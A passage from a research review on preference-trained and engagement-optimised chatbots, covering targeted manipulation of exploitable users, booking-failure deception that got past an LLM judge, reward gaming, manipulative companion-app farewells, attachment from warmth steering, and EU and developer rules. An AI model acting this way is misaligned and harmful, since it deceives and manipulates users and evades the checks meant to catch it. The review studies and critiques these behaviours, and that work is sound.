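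The cue needn't have anything to do with vulnerability. In a follow-up with equal numbers of exploitable and other users, the notes differed only in favourite colour, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to treat the two groups differently even faster than when the notes called people gullible, perhaps because that explicit label made the safety-trained model more careful at first. In another follow-up, the two groups had identical notes and opening messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It acted harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 percent of those with other users. Deleting sensitive traits from an app's memory would therefore not be enough to stop targeting, and when the cues are poor, the chatbot also harms users it mistakes for exploitable ones.

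### Safety tests and safeguards

Standard safety tests barely detected the change. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions after being told what the user believes the answer is. In another, it comments on a poem or argument that the user claims to like or to have written. In a toxicity test, it completes 400 unfinished sentences 25 times each. Scores on these tests often stayed the same even for chatbots trained only with exploitable simulated users. Chatbots trained with 2 percent exploitable users scored no differently from the original model.

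The tests missed the change because they contained nothing to trigger it. A chatbot that encourages gambling only when its notes describe a dependent user will answer quiz questions normally. Testing it in the therapy setting would work better, but a tester who samples users at random might need to try a great many before finding one the chatbot targets.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. In the therapy setting, this reduced harm only slightly, even when safety examples made up up to three-quarters of the training data. But it improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the chatbot had become safer.

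For the second safeguard, GPT-4o-mini (2024) judged the conversations, and the researchers removed those it considered harmful from the approved examples. They tried four versions: a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that got through.

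In the booking setting, filtering replaced one kind of deception with another. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder for users to detect than a false claim of success, which they would discover when they arrived without a ticket. The judge had access to the tool's errors and had been told that hiding them was deceptive, but it often failed to flag the discouragement. Training with the filter rewards responses that please users and get past the judge, so it can teach the chatbot the kinds of manipulation that the judge misses.

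### Training for sales, votes and likes

A firm might also train on signals other than users' approval of a reply. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta staff trained an ad-writing model, AdLlama, against a reward model and ran live comparisons. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for side effects of such training in three simulated markets. They had Qwen3-8B (2025) and Llama-3.1-8B (2024) write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source material.

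For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two competing texts, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Winner training fine-tuned the model on the text the majority preferred. Text feedback did the same but also trained the model to predict what each simulated person thought of the two texts. Each run updated a LoRA add-on and took one or two hours on a single graphics card, so even a very small firm could afford it.

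The researchers measured success by having trained and untrained models compete for the simulated audience's choices. The figures are percentage points above the 50 percent that evenly matched models would score.

| Task | Qwen, winner training | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, winner training | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +0.1 | +0.5 | +6.3 | +5.9 |
| Elections | +2.4 | +3.0 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
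| Social media | +5.4 | +7.5 | +2.8 | +2.4 |

GPT-4o then checked 1,024 texts per task for harmful content. These are the percentages it flagged, averaged over three runs of the check.

| Harm | Model | Before | Winner training | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
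| | Llama | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| | Llama | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

Harm rose in nine of the ten rows, but most of the increases are small. The abstract's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, or from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 29 percent. The abstract also pairs gains and harms that come from different models or training methods. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales from Llama's winner training with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing from Llama's text feedback training. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with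 Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

Some of the differences may be noise. GPT-4o flagged 1.8 percent of the untrained Llama's sales pitches on one run and 2.5 percent on the other two, and that 0.7-point gap is larger than the 0.3-point increase after text feedback. The definitions are also loose. The disinformation check counts any number that wasn't in the source as disinformation, even if it is true.

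The simulated audience was also odd. GPT-4o-mini played every member from a short biography, and the characters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou repeated the experiments with profiles that gave only age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, misrepresentation still rose by 18 percent on average and populist language by 19 percent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6 percent. The results for misrepresentation and populism are therefore the most reliable.

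El and Zou also tested whether the gain in sales carried over to people. In 49 pairs of product descriptions, participants chose the one written by Llama trained with text feedback 520 times out of 925, or 56.2 percent. That is 6.2 points above an even split, which is very close to the 5.9-point advantage in simulation, and chance alone would rarely produce it. But the 925 choices came from only 38 people, and the significance test assumes the choices were independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than the test implies.

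The human check shows that a model can learn from simulated buyers how to appeal to real ones, but it doesn't show that deception produced the appeal. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6 percent of the trained model's pitches as misleading. Even if those pitches had won all their comparisons instead of half, they would have added only 1.3 points to the model's win rate. Unless GPT-4o missed many misleading pitches, most of the gain came from something else, perhaps livelier writing. A firm might then be able to remove the false claims and keep most of the gain. Qwen's results also suggest this, since its misrepresentation rose while its sales hardly improved.

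### Whether real users would reward the same behaviour

Critics can object that these experiments built the problem into the simulated users. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their settings are unrealistic. Their booking tool always fails, and simulated users who follow harmful advice enjoy the result and rate the chatbot more highly. The researchers reply that a small minority of real users giving such feedback would be enough to cause the problem, because the chatbot can learn to identify those users.

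The reply is partly convincing. Some people do seek permission to drink or gamble, and they may press thumbs-up long before they face the consequences. In the booking case, users don't have to be vulnerable, because nobody can see the tool's error when they rate the response. But for a model to learn to target such users, they must rate responses often enough to influence training, and something in their notes or messages must distinguish them from other users. Simulated users rate every response consistently, whereas real ratings are rare and erratic. The experiments therefore show that targeting can arise, but not how often it would.

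Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which models trained on feedback from human annotators learned to mislead them about factual and coding questions. Annotators usually reveal nothing about themselves, so a model can learn what fools them on average but cannot target individuals. Users of a chatbot with a memory reveal far more, which could let a model target them individually.

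In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used feedback from real users to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model. It predicted whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would add a heart to a reply, which users did for only about one reply in a thousand. The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama-3-70B. All three were rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

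Hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the lower weight and by 28 percent with the higher one, to only 1.28 hearts per thousand replies. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the most heavily trained version began saying goodbye even when users weren't leaving. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, and in some conversations the chatbot said it in every reply.

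Gaming of feedback therefore happens with real users too. Saying goodbye too often is only a nuisance, but some of the other changes are more worrying. Average helpfulness scores fell by 4 percent with the lower weight and 16 percent with the higher one, and safety scores fell in both cases, although Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as maintained. The reward model sometimes marked down justified refusals, because users seldom give hearts to a chatbot that turns them down, and it was poor at telling true replies from false ones. Removing unsafe examples from its training data made little difference, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to restrain the chatbot. A small firm that copied the method without that reward would lack this safeguard.

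Han and colleagues report no targeted manipulation, but their checks could easily have missed it. They read sample conversations, measured how positive the replies sounded, and compared average scores. A chatbot that manipulated 2 percent of its users could pass all three checks.

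## Dependence: engagement, attachment and reluctance to leave

Users of Meta's chatbot rarely gave hearts, but companies can observe whether each user keeps replying and whether they come back the next day. Companion-app companies have trained models on this behaviour since at least 2023. Their tests show that small models can keep people talking for longer, but cannot show whether people come to depend on an app.

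### Rewarding replies that keep people talking

At Chai Research, Irvine and colleagues labelled millions of chatbot replies without paying anyone to read them. They counted how many messages the user sent after each reply:

y = 1 if the user sent at least K more messages, and y = 0 otherwise

With K = 2, which worked best, the last two replies in a conversation get a 0 and all earlier ones get a 1. A user may leave for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so a 0 doesn't prove that a reply was dull, but such cases matter less over millions of conversations. The team trained reward models on these labels, starting from versions of GPT-2 (2019) with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and used them to choose among GPT-J's candidate replies.

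In live tests on randomly assigned users, the gain in average conversation length grew with the number n of labelled replies used in training:

gain in percent ≈ 11.4 × log₁₀(n) − 50.3

Each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points. The formula gives a gain of 4 percent for 62,000 replies and 34 percent for 24 million. The measured gain at 24 million was higher, about 50 percent, mainly because the team had also given the reward model more of each conversation as input, which added about 14 points. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points. Having many users therefore helps a company more here than having a large model, although Chai also published its data for others to use.

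The abstract reports conversations up to 70 percent longer. Using one reward model to choose among four candidate replies lengthened conversations by 50.9 percent. In a separate test, choosing among 16 instead of four added 13.6 percent. The team may have reached the 70 percent figure by combining these two gains (1.509 × 1.136 ≈ 1.71). Chai kept to four candidates to limit cost and delay.

The team also tracked new users for 30 days under three reward models and compared them with users whose app had none.

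| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a rise of 30.3 percent means about 13 would be. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back, so two measures of engagement can rank chatbots differently. A reward model trained to predict the top star rating lengthened conversations by only 1.2 percent, which could be chance.

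Chai ran these tests on its own app and wrote up the results itself, and the paper still has placeholders where some figures should be. Chai randomly assigned users to groups of about 10,000, so the gains were probably real, but their exact sizes are less reliable.

### Three small models taking turns

A year later, Chai tested small models against a much larger one. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used two models with 6 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. The app picked one of the three at random for each reply. Each model could read the whole conversation, including the other two models' replies, so the user seemed to be talking to a single character with varied habits.

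On day 20, each of the three models had lower engagement on its own than GPT-3.5 (2022), which has 175 billion parameters. The blend had higher engagement than GPT-3.5, and more of its users came back. Only one model writes each reply, so the blend needed about a twentieth of the computation that GPT-3.5 did.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the small models on conversations and used a reward model to select their replies, but they describe neither step for GPT-3.5. A reward model might have helped GPT-3.5 just as much. The result shows that adapted small models can be better at keeping users engaged than an unadapted large one, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. The blend's lead over its three components is more convincing, since all of them had the same preparation. Lu and colleagues attribute that lead to the variety of the blend's replies.

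### What companion services run on

Companion services have since moved to larger models, many of them open-weight. Meta used Llama-3.1-70B (2024) for the characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe training 15 successive versions to be more engaging. They measured breadth (the share of days on which an average user chatted) and depth (the total engagement of those who chatted at all). After the public launch in July 2024, seven of eight new versions raised both in week-long randomised tests. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth.

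To help train the larger model, the team used small models, versions of Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether a user would answer within ten minutes, and chose training examples based on these predictions. The main reward came from paid annotators who compared replies, because user behaviour was too noisy. The reward model scored one version's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual range, but depth fell by 2.9 percent among real users. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65 percent as a warning that the chatbot has learned to write replies that score well with the reward model instead of replies that people like.

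Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, originally built its own models. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told *Wired* that it had stopped and relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Llama, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* dates the shift to 2025. These open models aren't necessarily small.

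Chai lets outside developers submit models. According to Latent Space, a technology podcast and newsletter, the company had 1.4 million daily users and was deploying more than 100 models a week. It had also cut the time for a live comparison from three or four weeks to three or four hours. A few hours are enough to measure conversation length, but not to find out who returns after a month, let alone who has become dependent. Faster testing therefore gives more weight to conversation length, which was the poorer guide to retention in Chai's own 2023 experiment.

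The best figures on the wider market come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI* that role-play made up about 52 percent of the tokens open-weight models processed there. This category includes companionship, games, adult content and interactive fiction. Token counts also overstate the share of long conversations, because an app usually resends earlier messages with each new one. In late 2025, closed models handled 42 percent of role-play traffic and open-weight models handled the rest.

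Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share among open-weight models on OpenRouter. But Aubakirova and colleagues point out that people often run small models on their own machines, and OpenRouter's data doesn't include that use. Total use of small models may therefore have grown even as their share on the platform fell.

Many people also use general-purpose assistants for company. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68 percent had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, so a study of dependence that covered only companion apps would miss them.

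### Four weeks with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

Usage figures can't show whether people keep talking to a chatbot because it is funny or because they feel bad about leaving. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves, but a study of dependence has to track liking, wanting and benefit separately.

Kirk and colleagues did this with a steering vector for Llama-3.1-70B. They first collected pairs of replies to the same message. One reply sought a relationship, for example by showing emotion, claiming experiences of its own or taking a personal interest in the user. The other was formal and impersonal. They then trained a vector v and added it to the activations h in one of the model's middle layers:

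h → h + λv

Positive values of the multiplier λ make the chatbot warmer and negative values make it colder, with a stronger effect further from zero. The researchers used five values: −1, −0.5, 0 (the ordinary model), 0.5 and 1.

The 2,028 people were each randomly assigned one dose and talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotions and personal lives, and the others debated British policy. Half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered questions again a month later. The table compares the two relationship-seeking doses with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial, on scales of 0 to 100.

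| Measure | Difference, in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Relying on the chatbot between sessions or acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

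In the first session, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warm chatbots and half from people growing to like the cold ones. A company that compared the two in single conversations, as companies typically do when collecting training data, would overestimate how much people will like the warm one later.

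Sadness at the end of the week rose with every version of the chatbot, by an average of 1.9 points a week, and it rose faster with the warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when the same question referred to losing the chatbot permanently, so the rise doesn't establish that attachment had been building steadily. The 6-point gap between warm and cold chatbots is stronger evidence, because all the groups faced the same ending.

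Three signs of attachment (liking, sadness and interest in future companionship) peaked at about λ = 0.5 and were lower at the full dose of warmth. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost human. They also had GPT-4.1 (2025) rate the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Models had been getting warmer each year, and the typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama with λ = 0.28. Ordinary assistants, including frontier models, were therefore already approaching the dose that produced the most attachment.

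Giving the chatbot memory of earlier sessions had surprisingly little effect. People saw it as slightly more of a friend but did not find it more appealing. This may be because warm chatbots seemed to remember people even without that memory.

### How many people showed signs of dependence

Although 23.0 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, this figure alone is weak evidence of dependence. The researchers sorted people into four groups by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, and random changes in the ratings would have put about a quarter of participants in each group.

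Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern. When the relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed emotional subjects, as a companion app would, it was one more for every 11, or about 9 percentage points. That difference is large enough to matter in an app with millions of users. But the pattern is a warning sign rather than a diagnosis, because a person can show it without having lost control over their use or suffered for it.

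The goodbye test measured behaviour instead of ratings. At the end of the four-week trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. The odds were about twice as high as in the single-session trial, which implies that roughly 28 percent did so after a single session. However, the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials. Within the four-week trial, people were on average about as likely to say goodbye to cold chatbots as to warm ones, so the test only partly supports the ratings.

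Warm chatbots improved people's mood straight after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones did, but this advantage shrank over the month. After four weeks, they had made no measurable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10), which makes attachment to them more worrying. These intervals rule out all but small average effects, at least for a few minutes of use a day.

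The subject of the conversations mattered slightly more. People who talked about their feelings finished the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who talked about politics. Compared with the single-session group, the politics group had improved and the feelings group had stayed the same. This suggests that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more beneficial, though again the comparison between the two trials was not randomized.

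### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Dependence makes it hard to stop using an app, but an app can also make a single conversation hard to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye before leaving. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5 to 23.2 percent, and it rose above half in some of the longest conversations. A farewell is therefore a clear signal to the app that a user, often a keen one, is about to leave.

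The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and said goodbye. The team collected 200 answers from each app, and two of the researchers independently judged whether each answer was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative answers to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
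| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps average 37.4 percent. Flourish, a wellbeing app, gave no manipulative answers in 200, so its true rate is probably below 1.5 percent. It comes from a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to more than profit, and unlike the others it sold no premium extras. A companion app can evidently let people leave, but a single app can't establish that the business model made the difference.

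The audit also can't show that the companies intended these answers. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, many of which users had created. Some characters may cling to people because their creators wrote them that way. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, which is surprising because it had trained reward models to keep people talking. Rewarding continued conversation doesn't inevitably produce guilt trips, or at least it hadn't in the models Chai was running at the time.

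To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 Americans chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then send it a goodbye message. Jessie replied with a scripted line, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The second column gives each tactic's share of the manipulative answers in the audit. The shares total more than 100 percent because some answers used several tactics.

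| Tactic and example | Share in the audit | Seconds stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 16 | 0.23 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 | 0.98 |
| Neediness: "I exist solely for you" | 21.1% | 42 | 0.93 |
| Pressure to answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 55 | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 98 | 3.60 |
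| Restraint: the character grabs the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 | 1.59 |
| Carrying on as if nobody had said goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

All five tactics kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye. The abstract's figure of up to 14 times more engagement refers to messages, which rose from 0.23 to 3.60. Time rose only about sixfold, and even the best tactic kept people less than a minute and a half longer. Participants said goodbye because the experiment required it, so some may have been happy to stay. Real users might be harder to keep in the chat if they need to sleep, or more susceptible if they have known the character for months.

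The reasons people stayed matter more than the extra time. Enjoyment did not explain the effect of any tactic. Curiosity explained why people stayed to hear the "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages in every manipulated group. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to the manipulative line. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it, even when the chatbot had just described grabbing their arm. An app that counted these messages as engagement would reward its chatbot for annoying people. Under Chai's labelling rule, for example, the manipulative line would be labelled 1 whenever an irritated user sent two more messages.

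Firms have a reason to limit these tactics. In a final experiment, the tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app and speak badly of it. Needy and coercive lines had the largest effect. A firm watching both usage and complaints would therefore tend to prefer the curiosity hook, which keeps people longest and bothers them least. It is also the tactic users are least likely to recognise as manipulation.

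### What users gain

Some people may benefit even though the averages in one trial were close to zero. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier study, which found that companions can relieve loneliness because people feel heard. Participants in that study talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the four-week trial. The relief may be real but brief, like the improvement in mood that Kirk and colleagues measured. It may also come from having any attentive listener, and then it wouldn't show up in a comparison of warm and cold chatbots, because both groups had one. Nobody in the trial was randomly assigned to go without AI. The trial also recruited a cross-section of the population, so its averages could hide a benefit to isolated people.

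Enjoyment counts as a benefit too. In the four-week trial, the largest group came to both like and want the chatbot more, and another 13.8 percent of participants came to like it more without wanting it more. If people value a conversation with a chatbot as they might value a novel, the conversation doesn't have to improve their mental health to be worthwhile.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. The writers described using AI companions for comfort, to explore who they were and to rehearse difficult conversations. They also described neglecting schoolwork and friends, and grieving when a company changed its model or the service went down. They felt guilty towards the companion even though they knew it was artificial.

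These posts show what can happen but not how often. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for terms related to attachment, distress and overuse, so contented users were less likely to appear. They also could not verify users' ages. The posts do show a kind of dependence that controlled trials rarely capture, in which the firm can end or alter the relationship at any time. Someone running an open-weight model at home is safer in this respect because nobody else can withdraw it.

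### The missing comparison between small and frontier models

No trial appears to have randomly assigned people to an adapted small model or a frontier model and then tracked liking, wanting and wellbeing. Chai's comparison with GPT-3.5 covered only engagement. Meta's annotators preferred the last pre-launch version of its 70-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o in 46.2 percent of comparisons, close to an even split, but they were judging replies, so the result doesn't measure attachment.

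Model size may matter less for dependence than for persuasion. Warmth changed people's attachment without making the chatbot more helpful, so attachment doesn't seem to require much extra competence. The farewell that kept people longest was a fixed sentence, which a model of any size could send. But each of Chai's small models had lower engagement than GPT-3.5 when used alone. A small model may also contradict or repeat itself over weeks of conversation, and people may leave before they grow attached.

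Kirk and colleagues have already built much of what such a trial would need. They also trained steering vectors for Llama-3.1-8B, but chose the 70-billion-parameter version for their trials because it best balanced strong steering with coherent text. Matching the warmth of a closed frontier model would be harder, because outsiders can't access its activations and have to rely on prompts.

In the researchers' tests, prompting had a weaker effect than steering. On a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, each unit of λ raised the steered Llama's score by 2.39 points. Equivalent changes in the prompt raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) by 1.83 points and that of GPT-4o by 0.78. The researchers also simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, for example to act more like a tool. The prompted models' scores moved by about 4 points, while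 those of a strongly steered Llama moved by less than 0.25. A firm with access to a model's weights can therefore build a companion that keeps seeking a relationship even when the user asks it to stop.

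## Which rules reach small models and the applications built on them

The third premise, that frontier oversight does not reach small models, is almost entirely true of the base model under an app like Wren. Other laws cover the app itself, whatever the size of its model, but most either require disclosures and emergency procedures or apply only after someone has been harmed.

### What triggers frontier oversight

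The EU's AI Act sorts models by training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

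Llama-3.1-8B (2024) was trained with about 7.5 × 10²³ operations, which is well above the lower threshold and about one-thirteenth of the upper one. Meta must therefore meet the basic duties for it, none of which concerns the model's effects on people. It has until August 2027 to do so because it released the model before the rules began to apply in August 2025.

The Commission can also designate a model below the upper threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Studies published by the Commission's research arm in October 2025 included a model's reach as a criterion, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But a large audience alone would probably not be enough to designate a small model behind a very popular companion app, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the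 capabilities of the most advanced models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It addresses catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Changing people's opinions or keeping them attached to an app would almost never qualify.

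### Manipulation in the EU's Code of Practice

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to show providers how to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires providers of systemic-risk models to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume providers that follow it comply with the law. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported the Code, while Meta said it would not sign.

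The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. It pays particular attention to long conversations and to influence that people cannot detect. For each risk, providers have to:

1. write scenarios of how the harm could come about;
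2. test the model, using prompts and fine-tuning at least as good as a likely misuser's;
3. compare the results with measurable risk levels that they fixed in advance;
4. release the model only if the risk is acceptable.

They normally have to bring in outside evaluators as well. This is close to a good test of an adapted small model, since it examines the model after someone has tried to make it worse. But the chapter applies only to systemic-risk models, not to the applications built on them. Its definition also fits propaganda much better than a companion app that keeps individual lonely users coming back. Dependence isn't among the four risks, although the Code mentions public mental health as something to consider when looking for others.

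Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

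### How leading developers treat persuasion

Developers also have their own safety frameworks, which list the capabilities they test for before release. These frameworks differ more on persuasion than on any weapon.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI will instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. An outside safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that this seemed reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a biological attack. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion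 as a subject for research. It agreed that society has to adapt to persuasive AI, but rejected this as an excuse for the developer.

EU law then brought manipulation back as a subject. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but calls its approach "exploratory". It sets no risk levels for manipulation, though it sets three each for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for a model on OpenAI's servers, but a developer can't monitor a copy running on someone else's graphics card.

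Google DeepMind moved the other way, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps it, also as "exploratory". A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to contribute to harm "at severe scale". The company recommends only moderate security for such a model, reasoning that the harm would develop slowly and that society could defend itself. Ordinary commercial manipulation would fall far below the threshold.

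Under the same framework, small models can affect how frontier models are released. When Google decides whether a release is acceptably safe, it considers whether other public models have similar abilities and few safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. If small open models were about as persuasive as frontier models, Google could cite them as a reason to release a persuasive frontier model with lighter protections.

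Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems and automated research. It leaves harms short of catastrophe to the company's usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Anthropic's framework for California lists cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

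The firm behind Wren altered a base model it didn't train. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

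Hackenburg and colleagues' fine-tuning on successful persuasive conversations shows how far ordinary adaptation is from that line. They used 9,270 conversations. Assuming 1,500 tokens each and a single pass through the data, the usual rule of thumb gives:

one third of the original training: 7.5 × 10²³ / 3 ≈ 2.5 × 10²³

fine-tuning: 6 × 8 billion × 9,270 × 1,500 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁷

The fine-tuning used nearly 400,000 times less compute than the threshold. To reach it, the researchers would have needed about 3.5 billion conversations, which is a third as much text as Meta used to train the original model. If a firm cannot determine or estimate the original compute, the Commission sets the threshold for a model of this kind at a third of 10²³ operations, which is still about 50,000 times more than the fine-tuning used.

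Using a system prompt involves no training, and neither does choosing among candidate replies once someone has trained the reward model. The adaptation that raised Llama-3.1-8B's persuasive effect by half therefore adds nothing to the quantity that the Commission measures.

Even a firm that crossed the compute threshold would take on few new duties. As the new provider, it would have to document only the modification and the data used for it. It would have to assess systemic risks only if the original model was already classified as posing them. A firm could therefore make an 8-billion-parameter Meta model more manipulative, using a third of the compute Meta used to train it, without having to test it for manipulation. The firm would only have to describe its training data to the Commission.

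The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently. A court might decide that a small amount of training had changed a model's capabilities significantly. But the Commission will enforce the Act according to its own reading, which it chose partly to spare the many firms that build on existing models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test, and expects more to meet it as firms spend more compute on them.

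### Whether compute is the right trigger

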